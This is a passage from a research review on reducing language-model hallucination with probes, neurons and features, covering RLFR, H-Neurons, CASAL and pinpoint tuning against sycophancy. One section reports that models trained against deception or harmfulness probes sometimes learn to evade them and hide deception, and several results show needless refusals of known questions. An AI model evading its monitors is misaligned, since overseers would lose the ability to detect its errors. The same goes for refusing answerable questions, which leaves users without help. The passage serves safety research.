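Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) turned this evidence into a training reward in *Features as Rewards*. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire's shorter account of the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, gives three possible reasons why a model might compute signs of an error and still make it. The model may not treat the task as factual recall, because people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts was too expensive. Or the part of the network that registers the error may have little influence on the part that writes the text. Goodfire did not test these explanations.

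A probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability. In its simplest form,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where developers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 0.85, the probe gives a probability of 70% that the claim is false. The probe is calibrated if about 70% of the claims with that score really are false. A claim usually covers several tokens, so Prasad and colleagues use probes that take a weighted average over them:

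$$p = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_t a_t v_t + b\Big)$$

Here $v_t$ is a simple transformation of the activation at token $t$, and the weights $a_t$ sum to one. The probe learns the weights too, so it can put most of the weight on a name or date and almost none on the words around it. Even a probe that detects errors accurately does not show which neurons cause them.

Prasad and colleagues compared probes with the model's own written judgement. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, write 256 attempts to correct or withdraw each false claim and then picked one. Picking by the probes' scores resolved 34% of the errors. Picking by Gemma's written grades, from 1 to 10, resolved 22%, and a single attempt resolved 17%. The probes had an advantage because they, unlike Gemma's written judgement, were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples. Still, they could only use information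 present in the activations.

### How RLFR works

To get labels for the probes, Prasad and colleagues sampled Gemma's answers to about 21,000 prompts that call for many facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each claim twice with web search. It found 65.5% of them supported and 22.9% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the responses. Gemma was much better at withdrawing claims than at correcting them, as 69.4% of its retractions identified the right error but only 14.7% of its corrections fixed the error.

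Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it reads | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Each token | Whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before |
| Classification | A whole claim | The probability that the claim is unsupported |
| Retraction | A retraction | The probability that it withdraws the right error |
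| Correction | A correction | The probability that it fixes the error without adding another |

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them. The localisation probe uses the frozen copy's activations to find claims in the answers, and the classification probe flags those it gives at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported. The policy then receives each flagged claim in a separate context and writes 32 responses, each of which maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. If the claim is "the capital of Toledo District is Belmopan", the policy might write that the capital is Punta Gorda, or that it is not sure which town is the capital.

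The frozen copy reads the responses as well, and the matching probe scores them. It also judges, in words, whether each response is legible and specific. The reward is in essence the product of these judgements and the probe's score, so a response that fails either judgement earns nothing, however high the probe's score. The full rules subtract 0.2 for illegible responses. For responses that pass, the rewards are

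$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{correct}} &= \text{clip}(p_c,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)\\
R_{\text{retract}} &= 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p_r - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)
\end{aligned}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the scores from the correction and retraction probes, and clip keeps a value within the two limits. A correction that a stricter judgement finds too vague can earn at most 0.65. The term $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs.

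Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. The responses to the Toledo claim would then earn the following rewards, with invented probe scores:

| Response | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Punta Gorda, not Belmopan | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| I'm not sure that Belmopan is the capital of Toledo | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Some of this may be wrong | 0.90 | 0 |
| Garbled text | – | −0.2 |

With calibrated probes, this reward works like the threshold scoring rule. When $\lambda$ is zero, a retraction that is almost certain to succeed gets a reward of about 0.62, so the policy should attempt a correction only if the correction has more than about a 62% chance of being right.

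Retracting errors was easier to learn than fixing them. After 60 updates, the policy correctly retracted 50% of the errors that the probes caught, but it fixed under 3%. The rising $\lambda$ then made retractions less rewarding. After 360 updates, the policy retracted 36% and fixed 17%, so it resolved about the same share in total but gave the user the right fact more often.

### Accuracy and cost of the probes

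On separate validation data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen unsupported claim had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen supported one. In use, the probe scores claims that the localisation probe has marked out, sometimes imperfectly, and it runs on the activations of the trained policy. With the threshold of 0.7 and repairs placed in the answer, precision was 85%, about what a calibrated probe would give, since the flagged claims have scores between 0.7 and 1. Recall was 56%, so the pipeline missed almost half of the hallucinations. The detector behind BALTO, which could compare claims with a supplied document, found 92%.

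Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to provide rewards for the first 300 updates would have cost at least $344,064. The probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about a ninetieth as much per rewarded response. Neither figure includes the labels used to train the two reward probes. Gemini produced these by grading about 659,000 responses, which would cost roughly $23,000 at the same price per search. With the labels included, the probes cost about a thirteenth as much as Gemini for one training run, and the saving grows if the developer reuses them.

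### What the 58% reduction consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts. This figure is for the trained model combined with the probes, which run while the model writes. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 responses. A majority vote decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and the system inserts the highest-scoring response of that type into the answer. The model then continues writing.

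The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per answer. The third column subtracts the errors the repairs resolved and adds the supported claims they wrongly changed.

| Set-up | Unsupported claims | After repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted repairs | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
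| Trained model with probes, one response per claim | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 responses | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from the trained policy. Another 35 come from the effect of inserted repairs on the text that follows. Once an answer contains a correction, the model no longer builds on the mistake, and it may also become more careful. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the new training, since Goodfire reports a reduction of about 25 points when the original model writes the repairs.

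The remaining 13 points come from errors that the repairs resolve directly. Over half of these repairs are retractions, which leave the false claim in the answer and then withdraw it. Gemini both labelled the training data and counted the errors, so the probes and the final score may share its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report a rate of agreement.

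### What remains when only the weights change

A targeted penalty is meant to work without a monitor beside the deployed model, so the relevant result is 10%, not 58%. That 10% is also an indirect effect, because the rewards applied to repairs that the policy wrote in a separate context, never to the claims in its original answers. Learning to repair false claims apparently made the model a little less likely to write them. In a single run, supervised fine-tuning on the same graded repairs made the model better at repairing errors but did not have this effect.

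The experiment therefore did not test the more direct method of using the classification probe's score to set a BALTO-style penalty on each false claim. On answers without inserted repairs, the probe had 88% precision and 61% recall, so about 40% of false claims would go unpenalised. It would also wrongly penalise about one claim for every seven false claims it caught. BALTO tolerated missed errors fairly well, but a probe's misses may not be random. If they are mostly confident errors, the penalty would leave the most misleading hallucinations in place.

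An earlier version of RLFR that used Gemma's written grades as the reward made the policy hallucinate more. Prasad and colleagues blame the grades, which did not separate good repairs from bad ones well. They did not repeat this run with the final method because of its cost.

### Side effects

The trained model made fewer errors while saying about as much. Without inserted repairs, its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training. In 999 blind comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained model's answers won 50.9% of the time.

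Prasad and colleagues also measured how much training changed the model's probabilities. On text written by the original model, the average KL divergence was 0.0166 per token in unsupported claims and 0.0127 in supported ones. The difference is modest, though they take it as evidence of a targeted update. There were almost three times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so if the two kinds are similar in length, about 70% of the total change fell on supported claims. Models are also often less certain when they invent something, and even an untargeted update can change the probabilities of uncertain tokens more.

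Scores on standard tests changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.8% | 83.6% |

Scores on four other reasoning tests changed by at most 0.4 points. The two-point loss on MMLU is unlikely to be chance, because the test has about 14,000 questions, although Prasad and colleagues call the two models similar across the board. The model may have lost knowledge, or it may format its answers in a way that the scoring program reads less reliably. The MATH result is weak evidence either way, because Google reports 83.8% for the same original model, which suggests that the test set-up missed most of the model's ability.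 None of the ten tests measures safety or uses held-out known facts.

The inserted repairs made about 3% of the answers containing them incoherent. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began with a useful correction, later said it knew of no such case, and then kept making and withdrawing statements about it.

Training also removed a safeguard against the detector's mistakes. When the probes wrongly flagged a supported claim, the original model maintained it 37% of the time. The trained model almost never did, presumably because the rules gave no reward for maintaining a claim. As a result, it retracted or altered about one supported claim per answer.

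### Does training against a detector teach a model to evade it?

Many safety researchers object to any use of internal signals in training, a practice the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. If a model is penalised whenever a probe detects an error, training can reduce the penalty either by making the model err less or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the errors. In the second case, the errors remain and researchers lose a tool for finding them.

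How easily this happens depends on whether the gradient runs through the probe. In some methods it does, because the probe's score is part of the loss. The weights can then change to move the model's activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary while the text stays the same. In RLFR, the probes read a frozen copy of the model whose activations depend only on the text, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

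Prasad and colleagues add that their probes are simple, which leaves fewer accidental patterns for a policy to exploit, and that the legibility judgements keep the text natural. They also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy. Picking the best of 32 repairs resolved 55.3% of the caught errors when the probes read the policy's own activations and 55.5% when they read the frozen copy's. Goodfire concludes that it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

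Even with the frozen copy, a policy could learn to write false corrections that the probe scores highly. For facts it doesn't know, only a false correction or a lucky guess could earn more than a retraction. Gemini's independent grades improved during training, so this was not the main outcome. But the probes became less useful for choosing between repairs. In the original model, using them to pick the best of 32 repairs raised the share of errors resolved from 17% to 31%. In the trained model, it raised the share only from 52% to 55%. Either the 32 repairs had become very similar, or most of the remaining failures scored highly on the probes.

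Critics of Goodfire's wider plans expect this kind of problem to grow. One commenter in the online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that training pressure moves into whatever parts of a model researchers don't fully understand. The commenter was discussing a different proposal, in which developers choose which components of a training update to apply, but the argument would apply to any incomplete detector. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, defends research on such methods without endorsing their use. Nanda does not know whether they would be a net benefit in training the most advanced models, and thinks they are currently too cumbersome to pose an imminent risk.

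Experiments support both sides. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models either became honest or learned to evade the detector, depending on the detector and the training method. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) used programming tasks in which models come to cheat without being directly rewarded for harmful output. Training against a deception probe made some models honest and led others to hide their deception. The cheating models could gain from evasion because cheating helped them pass the tests. A hallucinating model usually gains less from a false statement, particularly if training also rewards admitting uncertainty.

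Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used probes only to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO, so no gradient ran through the probes. Toxic responses became less common, and probes not used in training still detected toxicity well. When they instead put a probe's score directly into the loss of supervised fine-tuning, the model seemed to evade that probe slightly, although newly trained probes remained accurate. They tested one small model with one random seed. They also cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that reinforcement learning could defeat standard linear probes but that attention-based probes, the kind RLFR uses, were harder to defeat.

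The most recent test lets the gradient run through the probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared probes that stayed fixed during training with probes that the researchers refitted after every update. In experiments on harmful requests, the models soon evaded the fixed probes and continued to comply, but refitted probes changed their behaviour. In a separate experiment on honesty, training against refitted probes raised a model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss on general tests. New probes could still detect dishonesty afterwards. Refitting did not require new labels, because the researchers ran the original labelled texts through the current model again.

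That honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs, not whether it gives a wrong answer that it has no means of correcting. A probe score alone also does not specify what a good response looks like, and in the experiments on harmful requests the models rarely learned to refuse. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, such as a recipe, or produced disrupted text. A probe-based penalty on hallucination could similarly reward vague or evasive answers unless the reward also covers their content, as RLFR does by judging specificity.

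## Finding the part of the network that carries the error

A probe can detect a false statement without showing which part of the network produced it. If researchers could find that part, a developer could apply a penalty there and leave the rest unchanged. Several groups have found neurons or directions linked to hallucination, but people often treat three separate claims about them as one: that their activity predicts hallucination, that changing them changes how often the model hallucinates, and that changing them affects nothing else.

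Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model writes a date. Dates are often wrong, so the neuron predicts errors. Silencing it reduces the number of wrong dates because the model writes fewer dates of any kind. The neuron both predicts and influences hallucination, but penalising it would also make the model write fewer correct dates. A unit is a safe target only if altering it in training leaves other behaviour unchanged, and there is less evidence that units meet this condition than that they predict or influence hallucination.

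### A few neurons that predict false answers

Every layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which turns the activation at each token into several thousand numbers, called neurons, and then adds up their outputs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched these neurons for ones linked to false answers. They measured the size of each neuron's output relative to that of the whole layer:

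$$c_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i z_i w_i \rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is the vector of weights through which it affects the layer's output.

Gao and colleagues asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words in false responses from those in true responses and from the surrounding text. The classifier gave each neuron a weight $\theta_j$, and its loss included an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

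The table shows how often the classifier judged new answers correctly. The figures in brackets are the results for an equal number of random neurons. BioASQ has biomedical questions, and NonExist has questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | Selected neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
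| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
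| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, so its results on the other sets are good evidence that the neurons predict more than wrong trivia answers. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where a classifier using random neurons did better. Random neurons also carry some of the information, and in Mistral-7B a classifier using them correctly judged 80.9% of the answers about invented things.

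### What changing the neurons does

To test whether H-Neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed a supplied text that contradicted known facts, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose and less common when it fell below 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

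The effect was modest and uneven. The compliance rate rose by an average of about 3.0 (apparently percentage points) per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. As amplification increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubting users more often at first, then less often. The main experiments include no comparison with random neurons. Of the four tests, only the one with false premises measures whether the model invents statements without being misled by a text or a user.

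These results also count against H-Neurons as a narrow target, because the same neurons affect sycophancy and responses to harmful requests. The side effects of silencing them are welcome in these tests, but one may be unwelcome in other uses. Following a document over the model's own knowledge counts as a fault here, but users want it in a summary, and BALTO's training on ConFiQA rewarded it. Silencing H-Neurons to stop a model accepting false premises might therefore make it contradict documents more often.

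Gao and colleagues checked the effect on knowledge only while choosing the neurons. They set $\lambda$ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the neurons silenced. This should exclude neurons that are essential for trivia, but because the TriviaQA score was used to choose the neurons, it is not independent evidence that the model keeps its knowledge. They say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that it is hard to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

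The H-Neurons seem to date from pretraining. When Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers to the base versions of the models, without refitting them, the classifiers still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance. They also found that the H-Neurons' weights had mostly changed less than the average neuron's during instruction training, and in Mistral-Small they were among the least changed of all. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning on better answers will alter these neurons much. Training can still change their behaviour, though, because changes in earlier layers can affect when a neuron becomes active.

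### Are these the only neurons that carry the signal?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. The selected neurons again predicted false answers. For Gemma, the AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare different quantities, the AUC's distance from 0.5 and the original gain in accuracy over random neurons. Comparing accuracies is fairer. With a classifier trained only on TriviaQA, as in the original study, they got 71.2% on TriviaQA (76.9% for the same model in the original study), 78.1% on BioASQ (originally 71.0%) and 65.3% on NQ-Open (originally 70.7%). The labels also differ, because Cavus and colleagues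 count a refusal as a wrong answer. A question that the model always declines therefore counts as a hallucination, and part of what their classifier detects may be refusal.

They then ran five tests, D1 to D5, to check whether the selected neurons are the specific ones responsible. D1 counts the selected neurons that have a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier did not select. D2 repeats the selection on resampled data and measures the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. D3 refits the classifier with an L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, and counts how many of the original neurons are still among the most heavily weighted.

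| Test on Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Result that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: closely correlated with an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | Above about 30% |
| D2: overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | Below 0.7 |
| D3: also selected under an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% | Below 50% |

Every result falls on the doubtful side of the thresholds, although Cavus and colleagues describe these as rules of thumb. An overlap of 0.47 means two selections of ten neurons share only about six.

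The L1 penalty explains the pattern. If two neurons always have the same activity, the classifier's output depends only on the sum of their weights. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. The L2 penalty is 1 for the first pair but 0.5 for the second, so a classifier trained with it divides the weight between the two neurons. With real neurons, which are similar but not identical, the L1 penalty tends to keep whichever one fits the sample slightly better and drop the other. The selected neurons therefore represent larger clusters of similar neurons, and a different sample can lead to different neurons being selected from the same clusters.

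D4 compares silencing the selected neurons with silencing random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers over 500 questions, averaged over five runs:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

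Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons, as a group, influence the model's answers, because silencing them reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount in both models. But the significance test compared the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the model whose random neurons were silenced. Silencing random neurons changed accuracy by −1.4 points in Gemma and +1.8 points in MedGemma, and the second change is twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from silencing the selected neurons. The evidence that the selected neurons have more influence than random ones is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests.

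The direction of the effect matters even more to a developer. Silencing neurons that supposedly cause hallucination made correct answers rarer, and so did amplifying them. If refusals count as wrong here too, the model may have replaced some false answers with refusals, which the accuracy figure can't show. Or it may have lost some correct answers. Distinguishing these possibilities would require separate counts of false answers and refusals. Cavus and colleagues did not test general abilities after the intervention, for example with MMLU, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

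D5 compares the neurons selected for different question sets. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than the near-zero overlap expected by chance. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, and no neuron appeared in all three. A few neurons recurred across the two models, notably number 4146 in layer 16, but nobody has tested the effect of silencing it alone.

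A classifier trained on NQ-Open detected errors on BioASQ with an AUC of 0.81, although the neurons selected for the two datasets had none in common. Different neurons can evidently carry overlapping information about errors.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found limits to this sharing. They tested five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral reasoning and vulnerabilities in computer code. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. Cavus and colleagues' classifiers probably transferred better because all three of their datasets contain short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination has no single neural signature. The label may also cover different kinds of error, since a wrong answer about a moral dilemma or a security flaw may be an error of judgement and not an invented fact.

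### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A different approach begins with one specific cause of hallucination, a question about something the model doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

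Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Features often match recognisable concepts better than single neurons do.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost exclusively on one group, and ranked each feature by its worst result across the four types of entity. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

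The features are informative but make many errors. On songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. A developer who used the "unknown" feature to choose questions for abstention training would miss nearly half of these songs with either Gemma model.

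Ferrando and colleagues tested the features' influence by steering the models along these directions. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base models, so chat training seems to have reused an existing signal for refusals.

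The "unknown" feature affected the recall of facts as well as refusal. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and in Gemma 2 2B these heads attended less to the name when the feature was stronger, even for famous people. A penalty that made the model more cautious by strengthening this feature would therefore risk making known facts harder to retrieve.

These experiments also used very large pushes, about twice the length of the activation. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B invented the answer "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. With a push of 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiments, it described him as a professional soccer player, although the data set contains only basketball players. Above 700, the output became increasingly garbled.

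### When a familiar name leads to a wrong answer

Researchers have traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Familiar names activate "known" features, which inhibit this refusal. The model therefore declines to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, but answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

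The same error can occur without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the "known" features, which inhibited the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. The model declined when asked the same question about a less famous researcher. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made it decline to answer about Karpathy too.

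This mechanism explains one kind of hallucination, in which the model recognises a name, lacks the requested detail and guesses. It does not explain why a model would get a calculation wrong or misread a document. It is incomplete even for names, because the interventions needed strengths well above normal, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan.

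Penalising the "known" signal itself would be a poor way to correct this mode, because the signal concerns the person as a whole rather than the one detail the model gets wrong. The penalty would probably make the model less willing to answer questions about Karpathy that it can answer correctly. The features found by Ferrando and colleagues have the same limitation. If a model knows a film's director and genre but not its screenwriter, the film counts as known. Training examples for this mode should therefore pair a question about an unknown detail with one about a known detail of the same entity. The held-out known facts should include other facts about that entity.

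### How precisely can a penalty aim?

The evidence supports only limited localisation. Groups of correlated neurons predict false answers to short factual questions, and broader directions affect how readily a model declines to answer. Nobody has yet found a neuron, cluster or direction that controls one kind of hallucination without affecting anything else. Both H-Neurons and the "unknown" feature also affect behaviour that a developer may want to keep.

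Clusters also make training harder. If nine selected neurons represent a cluster of several hundred, a penalty that silences the nine may leave the error in place, because the others still carry the signal. Penalising the whole cluster would be more likely to correct the error, but also more likely to disrupt the neurons' other functions. For now, these neurons and features are better suited to flagging likely errors than to choosing which weights to train.

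A convincing test of whether the candidate neurons are a safe target would compare the effect of silencing them with that of silencing random neurons and that of silencing the neurons most closely correlated with them. Cavus and colleagues propose a control using correlated neurons for future work. The test would count false answers and abstentions separately, and check how well the model recalls held-out known facts, how faithfully it follows supplied documents and how it handles harmful requests.

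## Confining the update to chosen weights or directions

A developer can limit what a correction changes even if no neuron or feature controls only one kind of hallucination. They can train a small part of the network and freeze the rest, or change the weights only in directions that don't affect chosen facts or behaviours.

### Training one layer to separate known from unknown questions

Ferrando and colleagues made models decline questions by pushing their activations while they ran. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, build a similar push into the weights, so the deployed model needs no extra machinery. Their method has four steps:

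1. The model answers each question ten times. The question counts as known if at least seven answers are correct and as unknown if at least seven are wrong.
2. At one chosen layer, the researchers record the activation $a(x)$ at the last token of each question and compute the averages $\bar a_k$ for known questions and $\bar a_u$ for unknown ones.
3. They give each question a target activation that lies further from the other group:

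$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha(\bar a_u - \bar a_k) & \text{if } x \text{ is unknown}\\ a(x) + \alpha(\bar a_k - \bar a_u) & \text{if } x \text{ is known}\end{cases}$$

4. They train one submodule of that layer until its output $\hat a(x)$ is close to the targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{unknown}}\lVert t(x) - \hat a(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{known}}\lVert t(x) - \hat a(x)\rVert^2$$

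This loss contains no example answers, so it relies on the later layers to turn a more strongly "unknown" activation into an abstention. The targets widen the gap between the two averages by a factor of $1 + 2\alpha$. If known questions average 1, unknown questions average −1 and $\alpha = 1$, the targets average 3 and −3. An unknown question that looks familiar, with an activation of 0.8, has a target of −1.2, but a known question with the same activation has a target of 2.8. If the layer receives the same input for both, its output can only settle between the two targets. The method can therefore only sharpen a distinction that the model already makes.

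Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between training one part of the layer's feed-forward network and another. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the three matrices in that network has about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. CASAL trains only one layer and uses only one token position, so it takes about a thirtieth of the computation per token that LoRA does. With 640 examples, it matched or beat other methods trained on 12,800.

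For each dataset, the table shows the share of unknown questions that the model answered wrongly, the share of known questions it refused, and its accuracy on known questions. The researchers did not use any of these questions for training.

| Training | TriviaQA: unknown, wrong | Known, refused | Known, accuracy | PopQA: unknown, wrong | Known, refused | Known, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
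| None | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

CASAL reduces hallucination about as much as the other methods and causes the fewest needless refusals, but the model still answers fewer known questions correctly than before. Refusal and accuracy rates add up to more than 100% in several rows, so the accuracy figures probably cover only the questions the model answered. If so, the share of all known questions answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80% on TriviaQA and from about 75% to 68% on PopQA.

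General tests did not reveal this loss because none of them covers refusal of harmful requests. Accuracy stayed at 68.0% on MMLU, went from 77.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K, and went from 33.3% to 33.2% on GPQA. A developer who checked only these scores would conclude that the correction had no side effects.

Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, a set of questions about songs, films, cities and sports players. They report that wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the untrained model's hallucination rate and accuracy in this comparison are identical to its scores on the TriviaQA web questions, and the paper gives a different EntityQA accuracy elsewhere. The comparison between trained models is more informative, with rates of 11.7% for CASAL, 12.8% for GRPO, 18.3% for DPO and 23.1% for supervised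 fine-tuning.

Some of the abstentions are also followed by new errors. When asked about the genre of the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy", the trained model sometimes said it couldn't find the song and then attributed it to Technotronic, though Technohead recorded it. A score that counts such a response as an abstention misses the false attribution.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images, CASAL reduced wrong answers to unknown questions about dishes from 72.4% to 33.3%, but refusals of known questions rose from 13.9% to 25.4%. All the experiments use short factual questions. CASAL sets its target before the answer begins, so it isn't designed for an error such as one invented percentage in a long financial report.

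### Tuning selected attention heads

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer, is told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then apologises and changes its answer. In their method, supervised pinpoint tuning, they choose which weights to train by looking for the attention heads that contribute most to the apology.

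To score a head, they run the model on the user's challenge and replace that head's output with its output on a supportive version, "I do think that's right". They then measure the relative change in

$$F = \frac{y(\text{Apologies})}{y(\text{Apologies}) + y(\text{Yes})}$$

where $y$ is the model's normalised score for starting its reply with that word. If $F$ falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the head has an effect of −5.3%. The strongest head in Llama-2-13B had an effect of −5.1%. Chen and colleagues then apply the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, but update only the 32 to 192 heads with the largest effects, depending on the size of the model. The training examples show the model keeping correct answers and revising wrong ones.

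The next table compares this with fine-tuning all the weights on the same examples. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text.

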